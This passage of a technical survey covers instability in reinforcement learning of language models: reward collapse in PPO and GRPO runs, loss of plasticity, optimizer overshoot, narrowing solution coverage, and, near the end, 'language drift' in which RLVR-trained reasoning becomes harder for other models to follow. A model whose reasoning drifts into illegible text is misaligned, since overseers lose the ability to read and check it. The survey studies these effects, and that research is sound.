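Luck also affects the rewards in Bandit and Frozen Lake, where a good choice can earn nothing. Sokoban has no such randomness, so the model's collapse there is better evidence that training can fail even when rewards are correct.

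The warning signs came at different times in the three PPO runs that Wang and colleagues describe:

| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | drops at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest around step 70 | peaks at step 120 | step 170 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | step 110 |

The spread is the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same task. In Frozen Lake and Bandit, it fell about 50 steps before the average reward peaked or collapsed, but in Sokoban it gave no advance warning. A low spread can also be a sign of success. Once gradients spiked, recovery was unlikely. Entropy fell steadily in a healthy GRPO run on Frozen Lake, but it rose rapidly or changed erratically in the failed runs on Bandit and Sokoban.

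As a remedy, Wang and colleagues rank the tasks in each batch by the spread of their rewards and train only on those with the widest spread. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the rollouts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The method helped GRPO only modestly.

The 2026 follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, shows that entropy can't detect template reasoning, because a model may vary its wording on each task while using the same template on all of them. The researchers instead take a piece of reasoning and compute its probability after each task in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the task, it is usually most probable after the task it was written for. If it is a template, that task ranks first no more often than chance, or once in 64 for a batch of 64 tasks. In an unfiltered run, the rate of correct matches fell before the success rate did.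 Across runs, a related score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures.

*RAGEN-2* also tests whether reward variance itself affects performance. Four Sokoban runs used the same settings, but each trained on a different quarter of the tasks, ranked by reward variance. Success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the timing of warning signs.

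In another Sokoban comparison, selecting the most varied tasks raised success from 12.9% to 23.6%. Keeping all tasks but only the half of the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards raised it to 16.8%. The second method also cut the score for task-dependent reasoning from 0.83 to 0.20, so this score can fall while success rises.

### Why many turns add risk

In both single-answer mathematics and search, one reward covers everything the model writes. But a search transcript contains several decisions, and an early one can be right in almost every attempt. According to the Search-R1 study, models settle on how to write queries sooner than on how to interpret the results. When a model misinterprets the results of a good query, training penalizes the query too.

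Tool outputs worsen the problem because they differ from the text a model would write itself. On 50 training questions, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned models assigned lower average probabilities to the text they wrote after each successive round of search. Lower probabilities mean larger prediction errors, which increase the interference between answers. Search engines also return the same passages for differently worded queries, as in the rugby example, so the contexts of right and wrong answers become more alike.

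More turns also mean more chances to fail. If a model handles each turn properly 95% of the time, it gets through five turns without an error only 77% of the time. The reward at the end doesn't identify which turn went wrong.

The number of turns alone doesn't determine whether training collapses, though. Runs collapsed on Bandit, which has only one turn, while both PPO and GRPO improved on WebShop, which has many. Wang and colleagues attribute WebShop's stability to the model's strong start and knowledge of ordinary language, but they trained on it for only 100 steps, compared with up to 200 on the other tasks.

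### Displacement or numerical mismatch?

The Search-R1 study and both RAGEN papers compared training methods without removing the mismatch between sampling and training software. The Search-R1 runs sampled with vLLM, and the original RAGEN runs paired vLLM with FSDP. The three studies show that a new penalty or a data filter can prevent or delay a collapse while the software stays the same, but not whether the collapse would have happened without the mismatch. In the VeXact experiments, removing the mismatch also removed the collapse, but those experiments used mathematics problems without search.

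*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* gives two reasons to doubt that mismatch is the root cause. First, PPO is more stable than GRPO in comparable search training, although faster sampling software should affect both. But Wang and colleagues saw PPO collapse on Bandit and Sokoban, and it was less stable than GRPO on Frozen Lake. Second, reward often declines before the final crash. In the VeXact study, however, the run with mismatched software also declined for hundreds of steps before its last drop, so a slow decline does not rule out mismatch.

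Results with GSPO are slightly better evidence for displacement, because GSPO dilutes numerical errors on single tokens. Training still collapsed on the search task, and adding LLDS raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 33.1% to 45.1%. But GSPO only dampens the mismatch, so these results don't rule out the mismatch as a cause.

*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) proposes a third explanation, in which importance ratios fall so steeply that the updates vanish. GRPO's gradient for a token is proportional to its ratio, so if a rewarded token's ratio drops to 0.1, the update that would restore its probability is a tenth of its normal size. Vanishing updates could occur alongside exploding gradients, since ratios can shrink for some tokens while they grow for others.

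Displacement and mismatch may also reinforce each other. Displacement makes tokens less likely, and mismatch makes some penalties on unlikely tokens too strong, which can displace more correct answers. This conjecture would explain why LLDS and an exact sampler can each stabilize training. A Search-R1 run with an exact sampler and no LLDS would test it. If the model still collapsed, that would mean displacement can cause collapse without the mismatch.

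## How a network can lose its ability to learn

A long training run can damage a network so that it learns less from the same data than a new network would. Researchers call this "loss of plasticity". It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses a skill but can still relearn it. The best evidence for loss of plasticity in reinforcement learning comes from small networks that control simulated robots or play Atari games, where a program computes the reward exactly.

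### A simulated robot that stops walking

In 2023, Dohare, Lan and Mahmood showed that PPO's performance can collapse if training goes on long enough. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduced this "policy collapse" in several tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Performance declined gradually in those tasks but did not decline in others.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) followed the effect for much longer. They used PPO to train Ant-v3, a simulated robot with eight joints, to move forward. At each time step, the robot earns a reward for the distance covered and a constant bonus of 1, minus penalties for large actions and hard contact. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot jumps too high.

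The robot's average performance over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Each run lasted 50 million steps, and after 20 million the robot was failing in every episode. The floor and the reward rule never changed. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. Two other simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, also got much worse in runs of up to 100 million steps.

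Dohare and colleagues attribute the result to both forgetting and loss of plasticity. In their account, the robot forgot a good way of walking, and the network then couldn't relearn one. But a robot that keeps failing also collects poor data, which would make relearning hard even for a network that had kept its plasticity.

Their image-classification experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the data. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, then another two, and so on. On early pairs, it classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th pair, it was at best slightly more accurate than a simple linear model. The later pairs were no harder, so the network's ability to learn must have declined.

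### What changes inside the network

Even in a fixed environment, an agent's improvement changes the data it learns from. A robot that can't walk mostly experiences falling. Once it can walk, it reaches positions and speeds the network has never processed, and the rewards it can expect from each position also change. The network therefore has to keep fitting new inputs and new targets, starting each time from weights trained on the old ones.

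As a network trains, some of its units stop responding. A common type, the ReLU unit, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If an update pushes the input below zero for every example, the output is always 0 and the unit's incoming weights get no gradient. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found growing numbers of inactive units across a variety of algorithms and environments. The paper defines a unit as dormant if its average absolute output, divided by the average for its layer, is below a small threshold. At a threshold of 0.01, a unit with an average output of 0.004 is dormant in a layer that averages 0.5.

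The weights also tend to grow, which can slow learning by making the curvature of the loss much higher in some directions than in others. If the curvature is 100 times as high in one direction as in another, a gradient step that reaches the minimum in the first direction covers only 1% of the distance to the minimum in the second.

The network's features can also become redundant. These are the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which it computes the probability of each action. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, put the features for many observations into a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_D. They define the feature rank as the smallest k for which

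$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2} > 0.99$$

or roughly the number of dimensions that capture 99% of the variation. Singular values of 10, 2 and 0.5 give a rank of 2. At a rank of 1, almost all the feature vectors lie along a single line, so the network can hardly respond to different situations in different ways.

Moalla and colleagues measured plasticity directly by training copies of a network, taken from different points in a run, to imitate a randomly initialized network. Each copy had the same data and training budget. Copies from later in the run ended with more error, and the error rose very steeply for copies taken around the time the feature rank collapsed.

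Dormant units, large weights and low rank don't fully explain why networks lose plasticity. In tests by Dohare and colleagues, dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made plasticity loss worse but left all three measures about the same. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) points out that most remedies have come from experiments rather than from a theory of why plasticity declines.

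### How Adam overshoots after a quiet period

Adam, the optimizer commonly used with PPO, can make the damage worse. It keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2,\qquad \Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here θ is a weight and η is the learning rate. (The full algorithm also adds a small constant to the denominator and corrects for the start of training.) With the standard settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m responds much faster than v.

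Suppose the gradient has been close to zero for a long time, then jumps to a large value and stays there. After n steps at the new value, the size of the update in units of η is

$$\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{\sqrt{1-0.999^{\,n}}}$$

This expression is 3.2 at the first step and peaks at 6.6 at the twelfth, whereas a steady gradient of any size would give 1. If β₁ and β₂ are both 0.99, it becomes √(1 − 0.99ⁿ), which never exceeds 1.

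Dohare and colleagues found that standard Adam repeatedly made very large changes to the weights in their robot experiments. Setting the decay rates of both of Adam's running averages to 0.99 made the largest changes much smaller and PPO's decline less severe, but didn't stop it. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) keeps the running averages but resets Adam's step counter when the objective changes, so that Adam's start-of-training correction applies again and limits the size of the weight changes.

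### Why PPO's clip stops protecting the policy

PPO's clip should prevent a policy from changing too much in one batch. Moalla and colleagues examined why it doesn't prevent collapse, using six Atari games and four MuJoCo robots, each robot trained with two types of unit. They ran five seeds per setting. Feature rank fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot set-ups, and performance collapsed in three games and on three robots. More passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier, but performance also collapsed with fewer passes if training lasted long enough.

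The collapsed policies had high entropy, the opposite of the narrowing described earlier. Every unit in the last hidden layer was dead, so the output depended only on constants. The policy chose almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation.

The clip acts on each sample separately. Once a sample's importance ratio reaches the limit, that sample stops contributing to the gradient, but updates from other samples can still change the same probability. These updates interfere little when different situations have very different features. As the features collapse onto one line, an update for any situation affects all the others. The strength of this effect depends on the dot product between the features of the two situations. In a language model, the same dot product between contexts determines how strongly a penalty on one answer shifts the probability of another.

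A two-state example from the study, with numbers added, shows how the limit fails. Suppose the network has a single working feature, equal to 1 in state x and 2 in state y. One action has a positive advantage in both states, and its log-odds are the feature times a shared number d. Because d starts at 0, the action's probability starts at 50% in both states. With the usual clip of 0.2, updates from each state stop when the action's probability in that state reaches 60%, or log-odds of 0.405.

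State y reaches the ratio limit of 1.2 first, at d = 0.203. The action's probability in state x is then only 55%, so x's updates continue until d = 0.405. By then, the log-odds in y are 0.81 and the probability is 69%. The ratio in y is therefore 1.38, although y's own updates stopped at 1.2. If the two features had opposite signs, making the action more likely in one state would make it less likely in the other, even though the action was rewarded in both.

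In the Atari runs, the ratios exceeded the clip's limits by the most around the time the features collapsed. While the features were still varied, their quality had no clear relation to how far the ratios exceeded the limits. The failing clip therefore helps to explain the final collapse but not the slow deterioration before it. After the collapse, PPO could hardly improve its objective on new batches, and the network had become much worse at fitting new targets, so the policy didn't recover.

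### Remedies in simulated control

Weight decay, also called L2 regularization, pulls every weight toward zero. On the ant task, it prevented the decline only at a strength of 10⁻³, with weaker settings failing to do so, and at that strength it left the robot stuck with a mediocre way of walking. Performance on Walker got somewhat worse even with weight decay. *Weight Clipping* instead puts a hard limit on the weights. With this limit, PPO kept improving on the tasks where it had otherwise declined, and each policy stayed close to the one before it.

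Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, replaces the units that contribute least. It scores each unit by a running average of its output times the size of its outgoing weights. From time to time, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so the replacement doesn't immediately affect the network's output. The new unit can't be replaced for 10,000 updates. In the ant experiments, the method replaced about one unit in each 256-unit layer every 40 updates.

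Continual backpropagation with weight decay of 10⁻⁴ kept performance rising throughout the 50 million steps on the ant task. It also prevented the decline on Hopper and Walker, but its results were sensitive to the replacement rate. In a preliminary comparison on the ant task, Sokar and colleagues' resetting method, ReDo, did much better than standard PPO but worse than weight decay alone. All these remedies used 0.99 for Adam's two settings, which accounts for part of their advantage over standard PPO.

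Moalla and colleagues tried to prevent the damage with Proximal Feature Optimization, which penalizes changes in the inputs to the network's hidden units between the policy that collected a batch and the one being trained. It raised the feature rank, reduced the number of dead units and kept the ratios closer to the clip's limits. With it, they saw no collapse in two Atari games where ordinary PPO had collapsed. Changing Adam's settings or resetting its averages after each batch also improved the features, but didn't reliably prevent collapse.

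These remedies may not help a run that has merely stopped improving. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found that some PPO plateaus occur because estimates from a limited sample no longer reflect the true objective well, not because the network has lost capacity. More data per update would help in such a case, but resetting units wouldn't address the cause.

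### Does this happen in language models?

The closest measurements come from pretraining, not reinforcement learning. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table. The models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens for each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which the main training never included, and measured how quickly the copy's error fell.

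At first, knowing other languages helped most of the models to learn Vietnamese, but all eight eventually became slower at it. The smallest got worse immediately after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of the languages also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes in the data aren't necessary. The researchers fitted the onset with

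$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. A model with ten times as many parameters would start to decline after about 6.7 times as much training. For 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts about 9 trillion tokens, but that model would be 22 times as large as any in the study.

RLVR runs use far fewer tokens. With 512 rollouts of 4,000 tokens per step, 1,000 steps produce about 2 billion tokens, over 4,000 times fewer than the predicted onset of plasticity loss. This makes it less likely that RLVR alone exhausts a large model's plasticity, but the formula doesn't account for how much each token reduces plasticity in reinforcement learning, where the gradients are noisier and the data change with the policy. The starting model may also have lost some plasticity during pretraining. Hernandez-Garcia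 and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues in which one-billion-parameter models did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens.

In reinforcement learning, larger networks aren't always better at retaining their ability to learn. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large, fully connected control networks had more dormant units and collapsing gradients late in training. Large networks with many of their connections removed mostly avoided both problems.

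There is little direct evidence of plasticity loss in RLVR. The studies of collapse in the previous sections measured rewards, entropy, gradients and token probabilities, but not feature rank or how well a collapsed model learns something new. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) discusses plasticity loss, but it attributes the shrinking range of problems a model can solve to interference, in which learning some problems makes the model worse at others.

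The control results may also transfer poorly to language models, because Moalla and colleagues studied small networks without the normalization layers and weight decay common in language models. Adam's overshoot depends on its settings. A batch full of uniform groups followed by one with many mixed groups could cause the overshoot by making the gradient jump, but with the values Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95), the largest update would be only about 10% above normal.

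Measuring dormant units in an RLVR run wouldn't settle the question alone. In the multilingual study, more than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, even though its share of dormant units didn't rise after the fifth cycle.

Lin's programming experiment looks most like the ant's failure to relearn, because the model did well when training resumed from an early checkpoint but didn't recover from a late one. However, the late checkpoint may write too few correct programs to learn from, even if its network can still learn. To tell which is true, researchers could train both checkpoints on the same correct programs, with the same budget, and compare how quickly their errors fall. If the late checkpoint learned just as quickly, its problem would be too few correct programs rather than a loss of plasticity.

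## What long training runs show about stability and range

Collapse under correct rewards is avoidable, at least on mathematics problems. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours (about 52 days on 80 GPUs) without a collapse. Some other training recipes in the same study became unstable after a few thousand GPU-hours. But even a stable run can change things that average reward doesn't measure, such as how many different problems the model can solve and how readable its reasoning is.

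### A run that levelled off

Khatri and colleagues named their recipe ScaleRL. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts per problem. They then related the average pass rate R to the compute C with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A (not the advantage here) is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

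The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the pass rate over the next 50,000 followed the curve closely. This is good evidence that the run was stable but a weaker test of the formula. The fit implies that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run could add at most about three percentage points. A flat line would have predicted the second half nearly as well. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse, predicting a ceiling of 100% from the same data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that how reliable such forecasts are varies with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

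The fitted values differ between set-ups:

| Set-up | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8-billion-parameter model, batches of 768 attempts | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches of 2,048 attempts | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

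A set-up with a higher ceiling can look worse at first. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard set-up has made 70% of its total gain, while the larger-batch set-up has made only 15%. Anyone comparing the two at that point would choose the smaller batch.

### Which choices raised the ceiling

In tests on an early version of the recipe, changes to the objective and the number format had the largest effects. Replacing DAPO's clipped objective with GSPO or an alternative called CISPO raised the ceiling substantially. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, in both the sampler and the trainer, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The gain from higher precision fits the evidence on numerical mismatch, which earlier work found to be especially large in that layer.

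CISPO replaces the clip with a truncated importance ratio, which keeps every token's gradient and also limits how strongly an update lowers the probability of penalized tokens. It was much less sensitive than DAPO to the exact value of the limit.

Other choices, including how the trainer averages losses over answers, how it normalizes advantages and its length penalty, mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. The evidence on the order of sampling and training is mixed. Training was much faster when the sampler ran continuously and received new weights as soon as they were ready, but the effect on the ceiling was small in the main comparison.

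When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling moved by no more than about two points, which was their margin of error from three repeated runs. Even with DAPO's objective, the model reached a similar ceiling, though more slowly. Several components probably protect against the same weakness, so removing one does little harm. Full precision in the last layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model within ScaleRL, but it helped Scout.

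Short experiments can easily miss the instability of the less complete recipes. The early baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. A version with a higher upper clip bound lasted roughly 5,000 GPU-hours, one with full precision roughly 6,000, and one with CISPO roughly 7,000. Several GSPO runs diverged midway. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not Scout.

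A rising share of answers that hit the length limit was a reliable warning sign of instability. At a batch size of 768, training usually became unstable when this share reached 10–15%. In ScaleRL runs with the smaller model, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training, partly because the software interrupts long reasoning with a prompt for the final answer. Overlong answers may be a symptom of instability as well as a cause, since they also appeared in the failed Clip-Cov run.

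### Resetting the reference model

NVIDIA's ProRL recipe kept a much smaller model improving for about 16,000 GPU-hours, but with more intervention. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on prolonged training, describes eight successive runs starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model to write long reasoning. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

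The recipe keeps a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001, 400 times smaller than in *DeepSeekMath*. Even with a small coefficient, the penalty can grow as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, until it dominates the objective and slows learning. NVIDIA's researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's running averages.

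Performance on the validation problems fell toward the end of the first run, then improved again when training continued after a reset with the same settings. In the third run, answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop, so the next two runs penalized answers that didn't end properly. Over the whole project, average accuracy rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in code and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

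These runs show that a model can recover from a decline. But each reset changed both the reference and the optimizer, so we can't tell from the recovery which of them mattered. The choice of snapshot probably matters too. In Lin's chained runs, a penalty worsened the results, apparently because it tied each new run to an already damaged model. NVIDIA's researchers also changed the data, the reward and the number of rollouts during training, so their success doesn't show that the recipe would stay stable without intervention.

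### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time before training, and after training solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 50%. The trained model does better with up to 13 attempts per problem, and the original does better with more.

For any single problem, a higher solve rate means a higher pass@k, so if average pass@k falls, the model must have become worse at some of the problems. If training instead raises the solve rate on a very hard problem from 0.1% to 5%, pass@100 on that problem rises from about 10% to 99%. Coverage at large k therefore depends mostly on how training changes the solve rate on problems that the model rarely solves.

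*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found the first pattern across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In one experiment, coverage fell as pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%.

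Six training algorithms gave similar results, and quadrupling the number of rollouts per problem helped only slightly. When the researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k, so lower entropy accounts for only part of the gap.

The researchers conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. But their evidence that the base model could have written the same reasoning is weaker, because they compared answer probabilities on only two problems.

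### Guesses, training time and tasks

Pass@k on mathematics problems counts lucky guesses, which can raise the score when a model gets many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer 64% of the time. A base model could therefore look more capable than it is if its guesses are more varied than a trained model's.

The paper that reported the original finding checked for this by examining the reasoning in correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a solve rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the difference, although the AIME sample is very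 small. It is less of a concern for the code results, since a wrong program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Another objection is that the runs that found narrowing were too short. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL's prolonged training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. ProRL's KL penalty is unlikely to be the whole reason, because in those shorter runs, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. But ProRL also used a different starting model and many kinds of puzzles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training time. ScaleRL's much longer run doesn't settle the question either, because its curves track the average pass rate, not coverage at large k.

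Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that the effect of training on a model's range depends on the task. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, then tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base models rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, though its pass@1 fell.

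The training data also mattered. Qwen's coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, moved in opposite directions depending on whether the researchers trained it on mathematics alone or added 5,000 coding problems.

Their explanation treats an answer as two choices, first a strategy and then the steps that carry it out. In an idealized version of the model, training on one set of problems restricts the strategies used on a new problem to those with the most support from similar training problems. The surviving strategies keep their original proportions:

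$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z \mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x')}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \mid x')}\quad \text{for } z \in \mathcal{S}$$

Here x′ is the new problem, z is a strategy, π₀ is the original model and S is the set of surviving strategies.

Suppose the original model tries algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 30% and a geometric argument 20%, and only the first two survive. Algebra then rises to 62.5% and search to 37.5%, while geometry disappears. The model gets better at problems that need search but can no longer solve those that need geometry. If the only surviving strategy were one the model had used once in a thousand attempts, coverage could rise sharply without the model learning anything new. The theory assumes that training problems don't interfere with one another and that the KL penalty is vanishingly small, so it illustrates a possible mechanism rather than predicting exact changes.

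Cheng and colleagues also had a language model group the solutions by approach. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those approaches may not have been new to the model, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

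Outside help can expand coverage more directly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* uses pass@k to find problems near the limit of the model's ability, adds a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the new reasoning came partly from the teacher, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can achieve alone.

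### Where alternative solutions disappear

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model can solve it one way or ten. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured the loss of alternative solutions on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, and a correct expression is itself a solution, so a lucky final answer can't hide bad reasoning.

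At several points in a PPO training run, Qwen2.5-3B generated 320 answers to each of 150 test puzzles. The last column shows the average share of each puzzle's valid solutions that appeared in those answers.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

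Training first broadened the model's range and then narrowed it. Zhou and Li measure the narrowing from step 50, because fewer than 3% of the base model's answers had a valid format. The final model still solved more puzzles than the base model and found slightly more solutions. Coverage therefore grew when measured from the base model but shrank when measured from step 50, and the base model's formatting errors make it look less capable than it was.

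The late narrowing also affected puzzles the model could still solve. On 58 puzzles that it solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of valid solutions it found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. Even with 2,048 attempts per puzzle, the later model failed to solve 33 puzzles that the earlier one had solved.

The probability of valid solutions fell most in the text before the first arithmetic operation. Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by their program and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to them at training steps 25 and 275. The average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 up to the first operation, which makes a token about 90 times less likely on average, but by only 0.28 afterwards, a factor of 1.3. In a separate series of GRPO checkpoints, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71.

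By step 275, the model had become better at finishing many solutions that it was now much less likely to start. Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operator of a valid solution and let the model continue. It completed a solution with that opening 11.3% of the time at step 50 and 21.2% at step 275. Among 28 openings that led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in the later model's own correct answers, the completion rate was 52.9%.

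This suggests changing how answers begin. Asking the model for a different method produced little extra variety. Blending some of its later layers with their step-50 weights raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Drawing half the answers from the step-50 model raised that share to 21.1%, but cut pass@1 from 27.8% to 16.1%.

On longer mathematics problems, a model's solutions can become less varied without reducing the number of problems it can solve. After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@64 over six benchmarks was almost unchanged, at 76.0% compared with 75.4% before, while the entropy of its first calculation fell by 30%. OLMo-3, which had gone through supervised training and preference training before RLVR, lost less variety, and its pass@64 rose from 78.4% to 82.8% during RLVR. The earlier training may have helped, but the two models also differ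 in their data and starting weights.

### Drift in the language of reasoning

In RLVR, a checker that scores only the final answer puts no direct pressure on how the model writes its reasoning. A model could gradually change the meaning of its words or stop writing readable sentences without losing any reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, call this language drift and define it as

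$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where P_human is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for problem x, and π is the model.

They prove that RLVR allows this quantity to grow without limit. The expected reward depends only on how likely the model is to give each final answer, so the probabilities it assigns to different reasoning texts can move arbitrarily far from those of human language while the reward stays the same or rises. Supervised training on fixed examples keeps the quantity finite, because a model that makes those examples too unlikely does poorly on the training objective.

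The proof shows only what the reward permits, which may differ from what training does. It also applies to text that stays readable, because narrowing alone can count as unlimited drift. Suppose people write a solution in either of two equally common ways, and a model learns to use only the first. As the model's probability of using the second approaches zero, the measured drift goes to infinity, even though every answer is in ordinary English.

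Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They infer that keeping reasoning readable may require some loss of performance. This conclusion is weakened by how they measure drift. Maximum reward requires the model to put all its probability on the best answer, which makes the measured drift infinite even if, as they acknowledge, the reasoning text stays the same.

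To test for drift in practice, they trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using either RLVR or supervised examples, with five seeds for each. They then showed three other language models increasingly long parts of each trained model's reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the trained model's final answer. If the reasoning is clear, the other models should predict the answer before seeing all of it.

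For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from the RLVR models was harder to follow than reasoning from the supervised ones, even between checkpoints with similar accuracy. One Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. RLVR runs that differed only in their seed were also worse at predicting one another's answers than the supervised runs were. For Qwen, reasoning from the two kinds of training was about equally easy to follow, and the RLVR runs were better at predicting one another's answers.

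Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma started with very low accuracy. Tests of three small models on one dataset aren't enough to separate this explanation from other differences between the model families. The supervised examples may also have made the comparison models unusually clear, which would widen the gap without any decline in the RLVR models.

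Larger models have shown related changes. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and that a penalty for mixing languages improved readability but reduced performance. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably reduced accuracy. Those passages apparently helped the models reach correct answers, so a reward for correctness alone would not discourage them.

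## Self-play in games: cycles, forgetting and blind spots

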